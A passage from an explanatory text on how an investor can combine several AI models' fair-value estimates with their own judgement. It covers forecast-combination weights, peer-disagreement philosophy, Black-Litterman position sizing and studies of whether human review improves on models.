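The estimated value of the share is just above its $85 price if the models are treated as independent, but falls below it once their shared errors are taken into account. The investor's error may also overlap with the models' errors, because they all read the same accounts. Allowing for that overlap moves the estimate back up to $83.7, since the investor's figure then adds less new information.

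All of these inputs are assumptions, including the $20 for the investor's error, which nobody has measured. In the second row, the estimate rises above $85 if the investor's error is larger than about $32. If the investor's error had a correlation of 0.9 with the error of the models' mean, the formula would give the investor a negative weight and an estimate of about $90.6, higher than both of the figures it combines. This is mathematically correct, because the formula treats $76 as an exaggerated version of the models' own error and moves away from it. But an investor who gets such a result has more reason to doubt the assumed correlation than to trust the estimate.

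### Why equal weights are hard to beat

An investor with a record of past errors could estimate the weights instead of guessing them. Forecasters have tried this for decades, and plain averages have usually done about as well or better, which James Stock and Mark Watson called the forecast combination puzzle. Wang and colleagues describe a 1982 competition with 1,001 data series in which the simple average beat the individual methods. In the much later M4 competition, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes that Bates and Granger's supposedly optimal weights perform poorly in practice.

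This is largely because estimated weights contain errors. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises an analysis by Smith and Wallis, who showed that when the best weights are close to equal, estimating them can work less well than making them equal. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), the estimated weights can even be further from the best weights than equal weights are.

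In the pump maker example, the choice of weights has little effect on the error. With a correlation of 0.6 between the models, the best weights give a combined error of $12.8. Splitting the weight equally between the investor and the models' mean gives an estimate of $81.75 and an error of $13.0, about 20 cents more. Even the 80% weight that wrongly treats the models as independent raises the error only to $14.0. However, an investor who uses that weight will think the error is $8.9 and may therefore bet far too much on the estimate.

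Equal weights are therefore a sensible default for an investor without a long record. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) similarly calls equal performance a plausible assumption when the forecaster is uncertain. Most of this evidence comes from statistical forecasts of quantities such as growth and unemployment, whose true values soon become known. It may not carry over fully to valuations by language models.

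### Splitting the difference with an equal

Philosophers have debated a more general version of the investor's problem, which is how far to change your mind when someone equally reliable disagrees. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the equal weight view, which holds that when you disagree with an epistemic peer, you should think you are no more likely to be right than they are. He calls someone your epistemic peer on a question if you think that the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it.

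Elga's main argument involves two friends watching a horse race. One thinks Horse A won and the other thinks Horse B did. If the first friend could reasonably be 70% confident of being right, each disagreement would be some evidence that the first friend is the better judge. After many races, they could be almost certain of it without ever learning who won. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that neither friend may favor their own judgment.

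An investor makes the same mistake by comparing 30 of their own earnings forecasts with a model's and assuming that their own were right most times the two differed. The comparison gives no evidence about which forecasts are more accurate until the companies report their earnings.

The view also covers advisers who are better or worse than you. If you expected beforehand that an adviser would be right in 70% of your disagreements, you should be 70% confident that they are right in this one. The view also allows for obvious blunders. In an example Elga takes from David Christensen, two friends split a modest restaurant bill. One calculates that each person owes $28, and the other calculates $280. The first friend can favor their own answer because they would have expected in advance that an answer that looked crazy to them was probably wrong. The investor could likewise favor their own estimate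 if given a fair value of $900 for the pump maker.

The result also depends on how many peers the investor counts. If the four models count as four peers, the investor's estimate is one of five and the average is $85.2. If they count as one, the average is $81.75. Elga notes that the calculation should account for how independently the peers reached their conclusions. The models' effective number is 1.4 independent models, and using that as the number of peers gives $82.8, the same result as Bates and Granger's formula.

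### Kelly's reply

The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view neglects the evidence. His paper *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* describes a case in which two people have the same evidence about a hypothesis. One is 80% confident in the hypothesis and the other 20%, and the evidence supports 20%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that the person who read the evidence correctly should have to move as far as the person who misread it.

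The problem is worse when both people start out overconfident. Suppose two people are 70% and 90% confident of something that their evidence supports at only 30%. On the equal weight view, 80% becomes a reasonable level of confidence once they compare notes and average their estimates, even though the belief is still badly supported.

On Kelly's Total Evidence View, what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and the opinions that people formed from it. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to several colleagues, each of whom independently rejects it. The mathematician should still become less certain, because anyone can make a mistake without noticing. The colleagues' opinions count for more as the number of independent judges grows, and for less if the judges have influenced one another.

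Elga and Kelly give the same advice to an investor who hasn't read the accounts. That investor has only the opinions to go on and should average them, as one would average two equally reliable thermometers that show 68 and 72 degrees. Elga and Kelly disagree about the investor who has read the accounts. Averaging Model D's original $117 with the other valuations illustrates Kelly's objection, because the mean kept a quarter of a mistake that one line in the accounts could remove.

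Kelly's view is harder to apply to disagreements that remain after the checks. Nobody can look up whether the pump maker's orders will keep growing, and an investor who has misread the evidence feels just as sure as one who has read it correctly. Kelly accepts this but gives no formula for weighing the evidence against the opinions. A reasonable procedure is to follow Kelly while there is still something to check, then give the conflicting opinions roughly equal weight, after allowing for correlated errors.

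### Is a model an epistemic peer?

Elga's definition of a peer requires only a certain chance of being right in a disagreement, so a model could in principle qualify. Other definitions require more. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, observe that the usual criteria, such as intelligence and freedom from bias, can hardly be applied to AI without misclassifying it. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that a language model's output is not a judgment because the system forms no beliefs and has nothing at stake.

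In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend a weaker comparison between AI systems and human experts. They argue that an AI system can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that it may combine features of an expert and a scientific instrument.

The investor can combine estimates without settling this dispute. Bates and Granger's formula requires only the size of the errors and their correlation, and it works equally well for any source, including a colleague or a model. But nobody knows how large a model's errors are on fair values, and they probably change with the wording of the request and the version of the model. The investor may therefore have to start a new record of the model's errors with each release, whereas a colleague's record accumulates over a career.

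One view is that if the models are more accurate than the investor, the investor should simply adopt their answer. Lange (2025) examines this position, which he calls AI preemptionism, in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. The main argument for it is that mixing your own reasons with those of a more reliable source risks making the result worse.

The formula shows when this is true for numerical estimates. The less accurate estimate deserves no positive weight only if the correlation between the two errors is at least the smaller error divided by the larger. For the pump maker, that ratio is 16.7 ÷ 20 = 0.84, so adding the investor's less accurate figure at the right weight improves the result if the correlation is below 0.84.

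Lange rejects preemptionism and treats an AI output as one reason among others. He thinks users should defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, except in four situations: the question lies outside the area where the system has been validated, the system shows signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider. When four equally reliable models contradict one another, the third situation applies even before the investor has formed a view. Lange also thinks few current AI systems would count as authorities.

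### A drug maker worth $20 or $100

Averaging can mislead when the possible values are far apart with nothing in between. Suppose a small drug maker will be worth $100 a share if the regulator approves its only drug and $20 if it doesn't. Two models estimate $100 and two estimate $20. The mean is $60, which the share won't be worth in either case.

A price of $60 can still be fair today. If the chance of approval is 50%, the expected value is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $20 = $60, ignoring the time until the decision and any reward for risk. But the investor can't infer the 50% from the two-two split, because a model may give $100 as the most probable value even if its estimated chance of approval is only 55%.

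Suppose the four models put the chance of approval at 70%, 60%, 55% and 30%, and the value is $100 with approval and $20 without it. If each model reports only its most likely value, the investor sees $100, $100, $100 and $20, with a mean of $80 and a median of $100. But the average probability is about 54%, which implies an expected value of only $63. The investor should therefore ask each model for the probability and value of each outcome, check the values, and combine the probabilities.

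Even a correct expected value doesn't show how widely the outcomes vary. An investor who buys at $60 will either gain or lose two-thirds of the money, so the position should be small enough that the investor can afford the loss.

### An estimate outside the models' range

Sometimes the investor's own estimate lies outside the range of all the outputs. Because the models' errors are correlated, their estimates may well all be too high or all too low, as the 53% figure shows. The correlation doesn't indicate which, so the investor needs evidence the models lacked to choose a value above or below the range. This can include the models' record of erring in the same direction on similar companies.

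Suppose the investor finds a local news report that the customer that accounts for 30% of the pump maker's sales is building its own pump factory. Assuming earnings also fall by 30%, the investor cuts their estimate from $76 to about $53. The models didn't find the report, so their estimates still range from $70 to $100.

Elga discusses a similar case, in which a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5% but doesn't know that you have been seeding the clouds. You should believe what the forecaster would conclude if they knew about the seeding, rather than adopt the 5% or ignore the forecaster.

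Investors can often find this out by adding the report to the request and running the models again. If the four models cut earnings by 30% and keep their multiples, their valuations fall to $70, $63, $49 and $63, which puts the investor's $53 inside the range. If the valuations hardly move, the investor should ask why, since one of the models may have found that the new factory will make a different kind of pump.

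If the investor has merely read the same accounts more pessimistically, an estimate far outside the range is hard to defend. The investor's estimate should then get its usual weight in the combination.

### From an estimate to a portfolio

After estimating a fair value, the investor still has to decide how much to buy. The Black-Litterman model uses a view about returns and the investor's confidence in that view to calculate portfolio weights, the shares of the portfolio that go into each asset.

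*FinSkillBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment tasks, breaks the calculation into four steps:

1. Start from the whole market's holdings and work out the expected returns that would make investors content to hold them. These are the equilibrium returns.
2. Write down each view, the assets it concerns and how confident the investor is in it.
3. Combine the equilibrium returns with the views, giving more weight to the more confident views.
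4. Choose the portfolio that best balances the combined returns against risk.

An investor with no views ends up holding the market portfolio. According to *FinSkillBench*, a common error is to skip the first step and start from someone's return forecasts instead. An investor who has an AI agent do the calculation should check for this error first.

For one share, the third step is another weighted average:

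combined return = equilibrium return + k × (view − equilibrium return)

k = τσ² ÷ (τσ² + ω)

Here σ² is the variance of the share's return and ω is the variance of the error in the investor's view. The number τ (tau) sets how uncertain the equilibrium return is.

The pump maker example uses an assumed volatility (the standard deviation of the share's yearly return) of 30%, a τ of 0.05 and an equilibrium return of 5% a year above cash. The price is also assumed to reach fair value within a year, so an estimate 2.6% below the price lowers the expected return by 2.6 percentage points. The last column applies to someone choosing only between this share and cash, whose holding is proportional to the expected return if the assumed risk stays the same.

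| Estimate | Assumed error | k | Combined return | Holding, compared with having no view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' uncorrected mean, $94.25, treated as independent | $10 | 0.25 | 7.7% | 153% |
| Combined estimate, $82.8 | $12.8 | 0.16 | 4.6% | 91% |
| Investor's own estimate, $76 | $20 | 0.08 | 4.2% | 84% |

An investor who averaged the original outputs and trusted the result would hold 50% more than someone with no view. After making the correction and allowing for shared errors, the investor would hold slightly less than that person. The investor's own estimate is much further below the price than the combined estimate, but it is less certain, so it changes the holding only a little more.

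These percentages depend heavily on τ and on the confidence in the view. With a τ of 1 instead of 0.05, the middle row's holding would be 58%. *Grounding Investor Views* (2026) notes that investors usually set confidence by subjective judgment. It proposes deriving confidence from the probabilities an AI system assigns to a bullish, neutral or bearish outlook. Confidence is lower when the probabilities are more evenly spread. This is more consistent than subjective judgment, but the probabilities still need to match how often the system is right.

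The spread between models is a poor measure of the error in their mean, because it leaves out the errors they share. Estimating that error from the spread gives $6.3, and setting ω from this figure would raise k to 0.45, nearly three times the value for the combined estimate.

### When to hold less, and when to abstain

A disagreement that remains after checking should usually move the position closer to what the investor would hold without a view. For someone who owns no pump maker shares only because they considered them overpriced, this could mean buying a few. The disagreement is a sign that the estimate may be far off, which raises ω and moves the combined return closer to the equilibrium return. The uncertainty about the estimate also adds to the risk of holding the share.

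Not every disagreement is a reason to hold less. If the models differ only because one of them counted the factory gain, correcting the figure removes the disagreement.

Sometimes it is best not to act on the estimate. The pump maker is a good candidate for this, because reasonable assumptions put its value at $85.2, $82.8 or $83.7, on both sides of the $85 price. These values differ from the price by at most about $2, while the error is at least $9. In the middle row of the table, the suggested change is a 9% cut to the holding, and trading costs could easily cancel the benefit. The investor should also abstain when the remaining dispute is about something they can't assess, such as whether a regulator will approve a drug. An investor who holds an index fund abstains by leaving the share at its weight in the index.

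### A test of AI bet sizing

Models can predict the market's direction correctly and still bet badly. Victor Haghani, James White and Jerry Bell of the asset manager Elm Wealth tested this in 2026 and described the results in *Advisor Perspectives*. They gave Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok front pages of the *Wall Street Journal* a day early, with mentions of market moves removed. The models could bet on or against US stocks and 30-year government bonds, and could use leverage to bet more money than they had. The researchers gave each model $1 million to start and told it to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor.

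Claude and ChatGPT made money on average, Grok roughly broke even, and Gemini lost a lot. All four bet too much, with average stock positions of 7 to 12 times their capital. At 12 times, a 9% move in the wrong direction loses everything, and Haghani and colleagues count seven days since 2000 when US stocks moved more than that.

They judged the bets by a rule known as the Merton share:

volatility to accept = Sharpe ratio ÷ risk aversion

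The Sharpe ratio is the average return above cash divided by its volatility. Risk aversion measures how much return an investor demands for taking risk, and Haghani and colleagues put it at 2 to 4 for a typical wealthy investor. Even with Claude's Sharpe ratio of 0.3, the best of the standard models, the rule allows a daily volatility of 7.5% to 15%, while the models' actual volatility was 20% to 40%.

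Smaller bets would have turned losses into gains. Grok would have finished with $1.27 million on average if it had cut every bet by 60%, and Gemini with $1.005 million if it had cut each of its bets by 90%. Large swings reduce the compound return because recovering from a 50% loss takes a 100% gain. The compound return is roughly the average return minus half the variance. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.16 and a volatility of 50%, the average return is 8% a round, but half the variance is 12.5%, so the money shrinks by about 4.5% a round.

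More capable versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT predicted better, but only Claude reduced its bets. In a separate coin-flip game, all four standard versions correctly used the Kelly criterion, a bet-sizing rule, but they didn't apply the same reasoning to stocks and bonds.

People had trouble with this too. In the original version of the game, 120 adults with financial training broke even on average, and about a sixth lost all their money. Six professional traders did better, and most of them bet sensible amounts.

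The game involved one-day bets with heavy leverage, so it is weak evidence of how a model would size an ordinary shareholding. Haghani and White also have an interest in the subject, since they run an investment firm and wrote a book on bet sizing, which they used in a follow-up test. When they told the models to read the book before playing, the models predicted about as well as before but bet much more reasonably, though Claude's and ChatGPT's bets may have become too small. An investor who asks a model how much to buy should therefore supply the sizing rule, the share's volatility and their own risk aversion, and then check the calculation.

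## Whether human judgement improves on the models

Bates and Granger's formula gives the investor's $76 a useful weight even assuming the models' mean is more accurate. Combining the two cuts the error from $16.7 to $12.8. But the formula uses fixed weights, whereas people usually read a model's output and change parts of it, which may make it better or worse.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

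Someone who claims that human judgement improves on AI could mean any of the following:

1. A person with a model does better than the person alone.
2. A person with a model does better than the model alone.
3. A person with a model does better than whichever of the two is better alone.

To show that combining a forecaster with a model adds something neither had, the combination must outperform both the forecaster alone and the model alone. It can outperform the forecaster just because a poor forecaster copies a good model, or outperform the model just because a good forecaster corrects a poor model.

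*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which the claims did not all hold. Participants from the same pool spotted fake hotel reviews or classified pictures of birds. Both tasks used the same interface, and the AI predictions shown to participants were equally accurate in each.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
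|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI raised people's accuracy on hotel reviews by 14 points, which its maker could truthfully advertise, but they would have been even more accurate if they had accepted all its answers. On birds, all three claims were true.

The third claim is a demanding standard because it compares the combination with the better of the two alone, and the investor may not know which is better. Someone who didn't know whether people or the AI were better at spotting fake reviews, and picked one by coin toss, would expect to be right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for the combination. Nobody has a good record of which is better at estimating fair values, so combining them can be sensible there even if the combination doesn't beat the better of the two.

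### The Spanish regulator's ten months

Each month, for each model and type of request, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk bought the five shares with the highest scores and bet against the five with the lowest, in equal amounts, and held these positions until the last trading day. The table gives the average monthly return in excess of the Spanish index, with dividends included in both.

| | Simple request | Structured request | Structured, then reviewed by a person |
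|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.7% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek | 0.7% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Gemini | 0.9% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| Perplexity | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Average | 0.35% | 2.24% | 3.04% |
| Correct predictions, all 35 shares | 55.4% | 57.9% | 57.1% |

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk conclude that the models need substantial human oversight to reach their full potential. Their results support this less firmly than the overall figure of 3.04% suggests.

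Going from simple to reviewed requests added 2.69 percentage points a month, and 1.89 of those points (70%) came from the structured wording alone, before any review. That wording also reflects human judgement, because a person wrote it and chose its measures and weights. But the person made those choices once, in advance, rather than by correcting answers.

The review added 0.80 points on average: 1.5 for ChatGPT, 1.2 for Perplexity and very little for the other two. The portfolios' monthly excess returns had standard deviations of roughly 3% to 7%, so a ten-month average is uncertain by one or two points. The reviewed and unreviewed portfolios probably held many of the same shares, which would make the difference between their returns less noisy than the returns themselves. However, the published significance tests compare each portfolio with the index, not the reviewed portfolios with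 the unreviewed ones.

Review did not improve the models' accuracy. They correctly predicted whether a share would beat the index 57.9% of the time without review and 57.1% with it. Accuracy fell for three of the four models, but the average drop is equivalent to about three of the 350 predictions each model made, too small a difference to show that review did harm. Accuracy also varied a lot from month to month. Under the structured request, ChatGPT was right about 12 of the 35 shares in its worst month and 25 in its best.

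Returns can rise even if accuracy does not, because they depend on only ten shares and on how far those shares move. Human review may have raised returns by correcting errors such as a misread ratio, which can push a share to the top or bottom of the list, where a mistake costs money. A few large price moves may also have happened to lift the reviewed portfolios, and ten months is too short a period to tell. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk advise caution about the point estimates for this reason.

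The trial lacks two comparisons. The reviewers never scored the shares on their own, so it can't test the first claim or the third. If they could have earned 4% a month unaided, using the models lowered their returns. Also, no model was given extra rounds with only a standard message to check its work. Since models often find their own mistakes when asked to look again, some of the 0.80 points may come from the extra rounds rather than the person's input.

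The timing is also a problem, because the reviews could continue after the first trading day of the month, when the simple and structured requests ran. Reviewers were supposed to use only information from before the month began, but one working on the third might already know which shares had jumped. Even a scrupulous reviewer could then search harder for mistakes in those shares' low scores. Starting the portfolio only after the review, or hiding current prices from the reviewer, would remove this doubt.

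Better inputs improved accuracy as much as any of these methods. Averaging the simple scores with scores based on official company filings raised accuracy from 55.4% to 57.9%, the same as with the structured request. The filings made no difference to the accuracy of reviewed scores.

### Analysts and machines before language models

The best evidence from finance for the third claim is older. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained an "AI analyst" to predict share prices 12 months ahead from company accounts, industry and economic data, and the text of disclosures. The model combined several machine-learning methods and was not a language model. They compared its predictions with human analysts' target prices from 2001 to 2018, using a database of 948,054 forecasts for 6,190 companies.

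The AI's forecast was closer than the analyst's 55.9% of the time. The figure was 54.5% in the version published two years later, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024). Much of the AI's advantage came from analysts' optimism, as their median target price was 8% too high. When Cao and colleagues used machine learning to predict and remove the analysts' biases, about 69% of that advantage disappeared. An investor whose past estimates are consistently too high or too low can make the same kind of correction with simple arithmetic.

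They then added the analysts' forecasts to the AI's inputs. In the 2022 draft, this hybrid beat the analysts 57.8% of the time and the AI alone 55.8% of the time. In the published version, it avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's, according to Maryland Smith Research.

The combination beat both of its parts, which shows that the analysts knew something the AI didn't. An algorithm learned from years of results how much weight to give each analyst's number. This is much closer to Bates and Granger's method than to an investor reviewing an AI's conclusions. Because no analyst read the AI's forecast and decided whether to overrule it, the result doesn't show that people can judge when to correct an AI.

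Cao and colleagues addressed that question more directly by studying companies for which satellite images, such as pictures of retail car parks, became available. Turning such images into useful numbers takes machine learning. Once the images were available, analysts covering these companies improved relative to the AI, but the improvement was statistically significant only at brokers that were hiring AI specialists. This supports the first claim, since these analysts did better than they had before.

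How well analysts did against the AI varied with the company, which is useful to an investor who disagrees with a model. Analysts did relatively well on small, thinly traded companies, companies in financial distress, and companies whose value lies in things like research and know-how. The AI did relatively well when a company published a lot of information. The same pattern held when the two forecasts were far apart. The AI was then more likely to be right if the company had many filings, and the analyst was more likely to be right if the company had a large share of institutional owners.

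The pump maker is small, so it seems like a company where human judgement might improve on the models. But the people in this study followed their companies for a living, and a private investor who has spent an evening with the accounts may not have the same advantage.

### From 106 experiments to 420 papers

Outside finance, researchers have tested people who actually do decide whether to follow an AI. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. To compare tasks with different scales they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

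g = (average performance with AI − average performance of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of performance

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). The first claim was therefore true on average and the third false.

Combinations of people and AI beat either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). They showed performance losses on tasks with a fixed set of options, like choosing between buy, hold and sell, and a small gain that could have been chance on tasks that involved creating something, like drafting a report.

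The third test is biased against the combination because each experiment measures people and AI separately and takes the higher result as the standard to beat. The higher of two noisy results tends to be slightly inflated by chance. This probably accounts for some of the measured loss, but it can hardly explain why the combination shows a gain or a loss depending on whether people or AI perform better alone.

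Most of that AI was not generative, and chatbots that discuss their reasoning might have done better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, with 1,955 results from 420 papers.

| Compared with | 2024, mostly older kinds of AI | 2026, generative AI only |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

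The same pattern appeared in an almost entirely new set of studies. The second row for 2026 uses much less data than the first, because only 54 experiments, which produced 171 of the results, also tested the AI alone. Leaving out the eight most unusual of these experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

AI agents did nearly all the work in *AutoAnalysis*, from finding papers to copying out the numbers. The agents ran on GPT models, and a Claude model re-examined samples of 30 papers. Claude agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full texts, and found no wrong figures. The researchers also checked small samples themselves. They acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors, so agreement between GPT and Claude offers only limited reassurance.

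Dividing a task between the person and the AI seems to help. In the 2026 data, combinations that did this performed better on both comparisons. Only three of the 2024 experiments had tried it. The researchers call the finding exploratory because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

Neither average is specific to investing, and whether people or models do better alone varies even within finance. The asset manager Mirova summarises research in which GPT outperformed analysts in just over 25% of cases, where each case was one company in one quarter. If that still held, analysts would usually do better than the model, and it would be reasonable to let them overrule it. But the result depends on which model is used, and models change quickly.

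### Anchoring, automation bias and ignored advice

Vaccaro and colleagues mention two habits that could explain the losses. People sometimes treat an AI's suggestion as a strong guideline and stop looking for more information. At other times they ignore good suggestions because they dislike automation.

The experiment with hotel reviews and birds shows how to tell whether people know when to trust the AI. Suppose they followed it on a randomly chosen share *q* of the hotel reviews and used their own judgement on the rest. Their accuracy would be

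73q + 55(1 − q)

which equals the observed 69% when *q* is 78%. People who had no idea which of the AI's answers were wrong, and overruled it at random about a fifth of the time, would have done just as well. On birds this can't be the explanation. No random mixture of 73% and 81% gives 90%, so these people must have had some ability to recognise which answers to reject. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on their own opinion.

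On hotel reviews, people wrongly discounted good advice from the AI. They spoiled more of its correct answers than they fixed mistakes, for a net loss of at least four correct answers per 100 reviews. An investor makes the same error by keeping the $76 estimate for the pump maker without considering why all but one of the models gave higher estimates.

The opposite error, automation bias, is accepting a machine's answer without checking it or missing what it left out. The AI alone got 27 in 100 bird pictures wrong, and people using it got 10 wrong. People may have avoided some of those 10 mistakes without the AI, and other pictures may have been impossible for anyone to identify. To tell which are which, researchers need each person's answer from before the advice. The people who gave up correct answers when every AI adviser contradicted them are a clearer case of automation bias, because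 they had recorded those answers first.

The omissions are probably harder for investors to guard against. An investor who checks every line of four reports on the pump maker will still not learn that its largest customer is building its own factory if none of the reports mentions it.

A subtler problem is anchoring, in which a number seen early pulls later estimates towards it, even when people believe they are working independently. Suppose the investor had read the four original valuations, which average $94.25, before doing their own work. If this pulled their estimate halfway from $76 to that average, they would arrive at about $85.1 and regard it as their own opinion.

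An investor who now averages $85.1 with the models' $94.25 gets about $89.7 and thinks both sides had equal weight, when the models had 75%. The investor may also take false comfort from how close the two figures are.

The second problem appears when the investor finds the factory gain in Model D's earnings. Correcting it lowers the models' mean to $87.50, but the investor's own estimate stays at $85.10. If they had seen the corrected mean from the start, the same halfway pull would have given $81.75. The estimate meant to check the models therefore still includes about $3.40 from an error the investor has already found and fixed. Writing the estimate down before seeing the models' outputs prevents this, and someone who has already seen them can partly correct for it by redoing the valuation from the accounts after each correction.

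### Do analysts take over a model's leanings?

Models could sway people's opinions as well as their numerical estimates. In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, Li and Yu (2025) examined this for ESG, the environmental, social and governance standards by which some investors judge companies. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral questions from existing surveys of human investors, 100 times each.

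The models were more favourable to ESG than people were. Private investors in the US expected ESG portfolios to return 5.2% a year over ten years and the whole market 7.1%. The models expected 6.6% for ESG portfolios and 6.8% for the market. Professional fund managers expected companies with good environmental and social records to outperform slightly, averaging 0.57 on a scale from −2 to +2, while the models averaged 1.19.

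Li and Yu's results are more mixed than the uniform leaning they describe. One survey question asked for a ranking of six things that determine a company's long-term value. Fund managers gave environmental and social performance an average rank of 5.01, close to last, and the models gave it 4.63. But GPT-5 ranked it at 5.23 and Claude Sonnet 4 put it last every time, so both rated it less important than the managers did. Today's models may not share the leanings of those from 2023 and 2024.

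They then looked for the same leaning in 32,516 research reports that 811 analysts wrote in 2023 and 2024. Detection software found AI-written text in 105 of the reports, written by 59 analysts. Before their first such report, these analysts gave buy ratings to companies with an average ESG score of 4.17 from the ratings firm MSCI. Afterwards the average was 4.52.

That comparison alone is weak evidence, because ESG scores or the market's taste for such companies could have changed over the same years. A stronger test measures how much more positive an analyst is about a company than other analysts covering it, and controls for fixed differences between analysts, companies and periods. After analysts started using AI, each additional point of ESG score was associated with a recommendation 0.08 steps more positive on the five-step scale from strong sell to strong buy. A three-point difference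 between two companies' scores therefore corresponds to about a quarter of a step.

This result is consistent with the models having changed the analysts' minds, but there are other possible explanations. The analysts chose when to start using AI, and may have done so when they took on more ESG work, for instance because their employer wanted it covered. They may also have formed their opinions first and used AI mainly to write up the ESG sections. About 70% of the reports with AI text discussed ESG, compared with 35.5% of the others, which fits this second explanation as well as it fits persuasion by the models.

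The third explanation is faulty detection. Li and Yu chose their software because it can keep false alarms to 0.5% or less of human-written text. But 0.5% of 32,516 reports is about 163, more than the 105 it flagged. The true false-alarm rate may be far lower, and random false alarms wouldn't easily produce a consistent tilt towards ESG. Still, some of the 59 supposed users may never have used AI, and analysts who consulted a model but wrote in their own words count as non-users.

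An experiment could settle the matter by randomly giving some analysts access to a model and comparing their ratings with those of the rest. An interruption in access that analysts didn't choose would also help. Other researchers have already used one such interruption, Italy's ban on ChatGPT, to study how the tool affects the processing of financial information.

### Where a person is likely to help

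People helped most in these studies when they had information the model lacked or could tell which of its answers were wrong. For an investor, this favours using human judgement for a few specific tasks over letting people adjust any result.

One way people can improve on the models is to supply facts the models don't have, such as a local report about a customer's new factory or a plumber's knowledge of which pumps break. Including such a fact in the request usually helps more than lowering the final number by feel. Trading on confidential information from inside a company, however, is generally illegal.

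Checking the source works for a different reason, which is that it gives the investor evidence beyond their own impression. The people who judged hotel reviews had only their impressions, and they couldn't tell good advice from bad. An investor who opens the accounts can see the $1.50 gain on the factory site and tell that Model D's earnings figure needs changing, whether or not they are a better analyst than Model D. A model can also do this check, so the person contributes mainly by looking at the original document instead of depending on what the model retrieved.

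The client's aims have to come from a person in any case. A fair value of $90 doesn't reflect whether the client needs the money in 18 months, already works for the pump maker's largest customer, or refuses to own certain kinds of company. In a survey by Alex Edmans, Tom Gosling and Dirk Jenter, a third of fund managers would not give up any return for better environmental and social performance. When Li and Yu asked the models the same question, none gave that answer. Neither position is a mistake, but an investor who doesn't state a preference may get advice based on the model's.

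Overruling a model has much less support when the investor and the model have the same evidence and the model has the better record. This applies to an investor who rejects a growth forecast only because it feels too high, unless such feelings have proved right before.

Investors can check whether their judgement improves on a model by keeping three earnings forecasts for each company: their own, the model's, and the final one after review. Suppose that after 30 companies, the investor's own forecasts have missed by $0.40 a share on average, the model's by $0.30 and the final ones by $0.34. The final forecasts are more accurate than the investor's own but less accurate than the model's, so the investor would have done better to leave the model's forecasts unchanged, although a gap of four cents over 30 companies could still be luck. Noting the reason for each change can also show which kinds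 of change help. If changes based on a document reduced the error and changes based on a feeling increased it, the investor can keep making the first kind and stop making the second.

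## What goes wrong when judgement is delegated to models

A record of forecasts and corrections helps only if someone makes corrections. Most investment firms in KPMG's survey required a person to validate their AI agents' work, but that rule doesn't determine whether the person or the model makes the decision. An investor has delegated a judgement to a model if the model's answer would take effect even when it was wrong.

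### Forty memos in two hours

Suppose an investment committee receives 40 AI-written memos, each recommending that the firm buy or sell a stock, and approves them all in a two-hour meeting. The meeting record lists 40 human decisions, although the committee had an average of only three minutes to consider each memo.

When the committee spends three minutes on each of 40 memos, it is giving formal approval. Effective review requires people with the time, independent information and authority to change the outcome, and the committee probably lacks all three. If the memos contain as many claims as those Luo and colleagues studied, the committee has about three seconds per claim. At the error rates in that study, 15 or 16 of the 40 memos would contradict the company's own documents at least once.

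More time wouldn't help the committee much if the memo is all it has. Its members could notice a muddled argument, but somebody would have to check the accounts to find that the pump maker's earnings include the sale of a factory site. The committee's authority to reject a memo can also be weaker than it looks. If rejecting one means missing that afternoon's trade and explaining why, while approving it needs no explanation, the committee will approve nearly everything.

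The committee could instead spend 15 minutes on each of eight memos and let the other 32 through. This delegates 32 decisions to the models, which may be reasonable if they are small positions within a fixed limit. Choosing the eight at random would also give a rough error rate for the rest. To test its own review, the committee could have a colleague plant wrong figures in a few memos, count how many the committee catches, and correct any it misses before anyone trades.

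### Asking until a model agrees

A memo can mislead even a careful committee if the members don't know how many other memos the analyst discarded. Suppose a stock is a poor investment and each of five independent models wrongly outputs "buy" 30% of the time. The probability that all five avoid the mistake is 0.7⁵ ≈ 17%, so at least one outputs "buy" 83% of the time.

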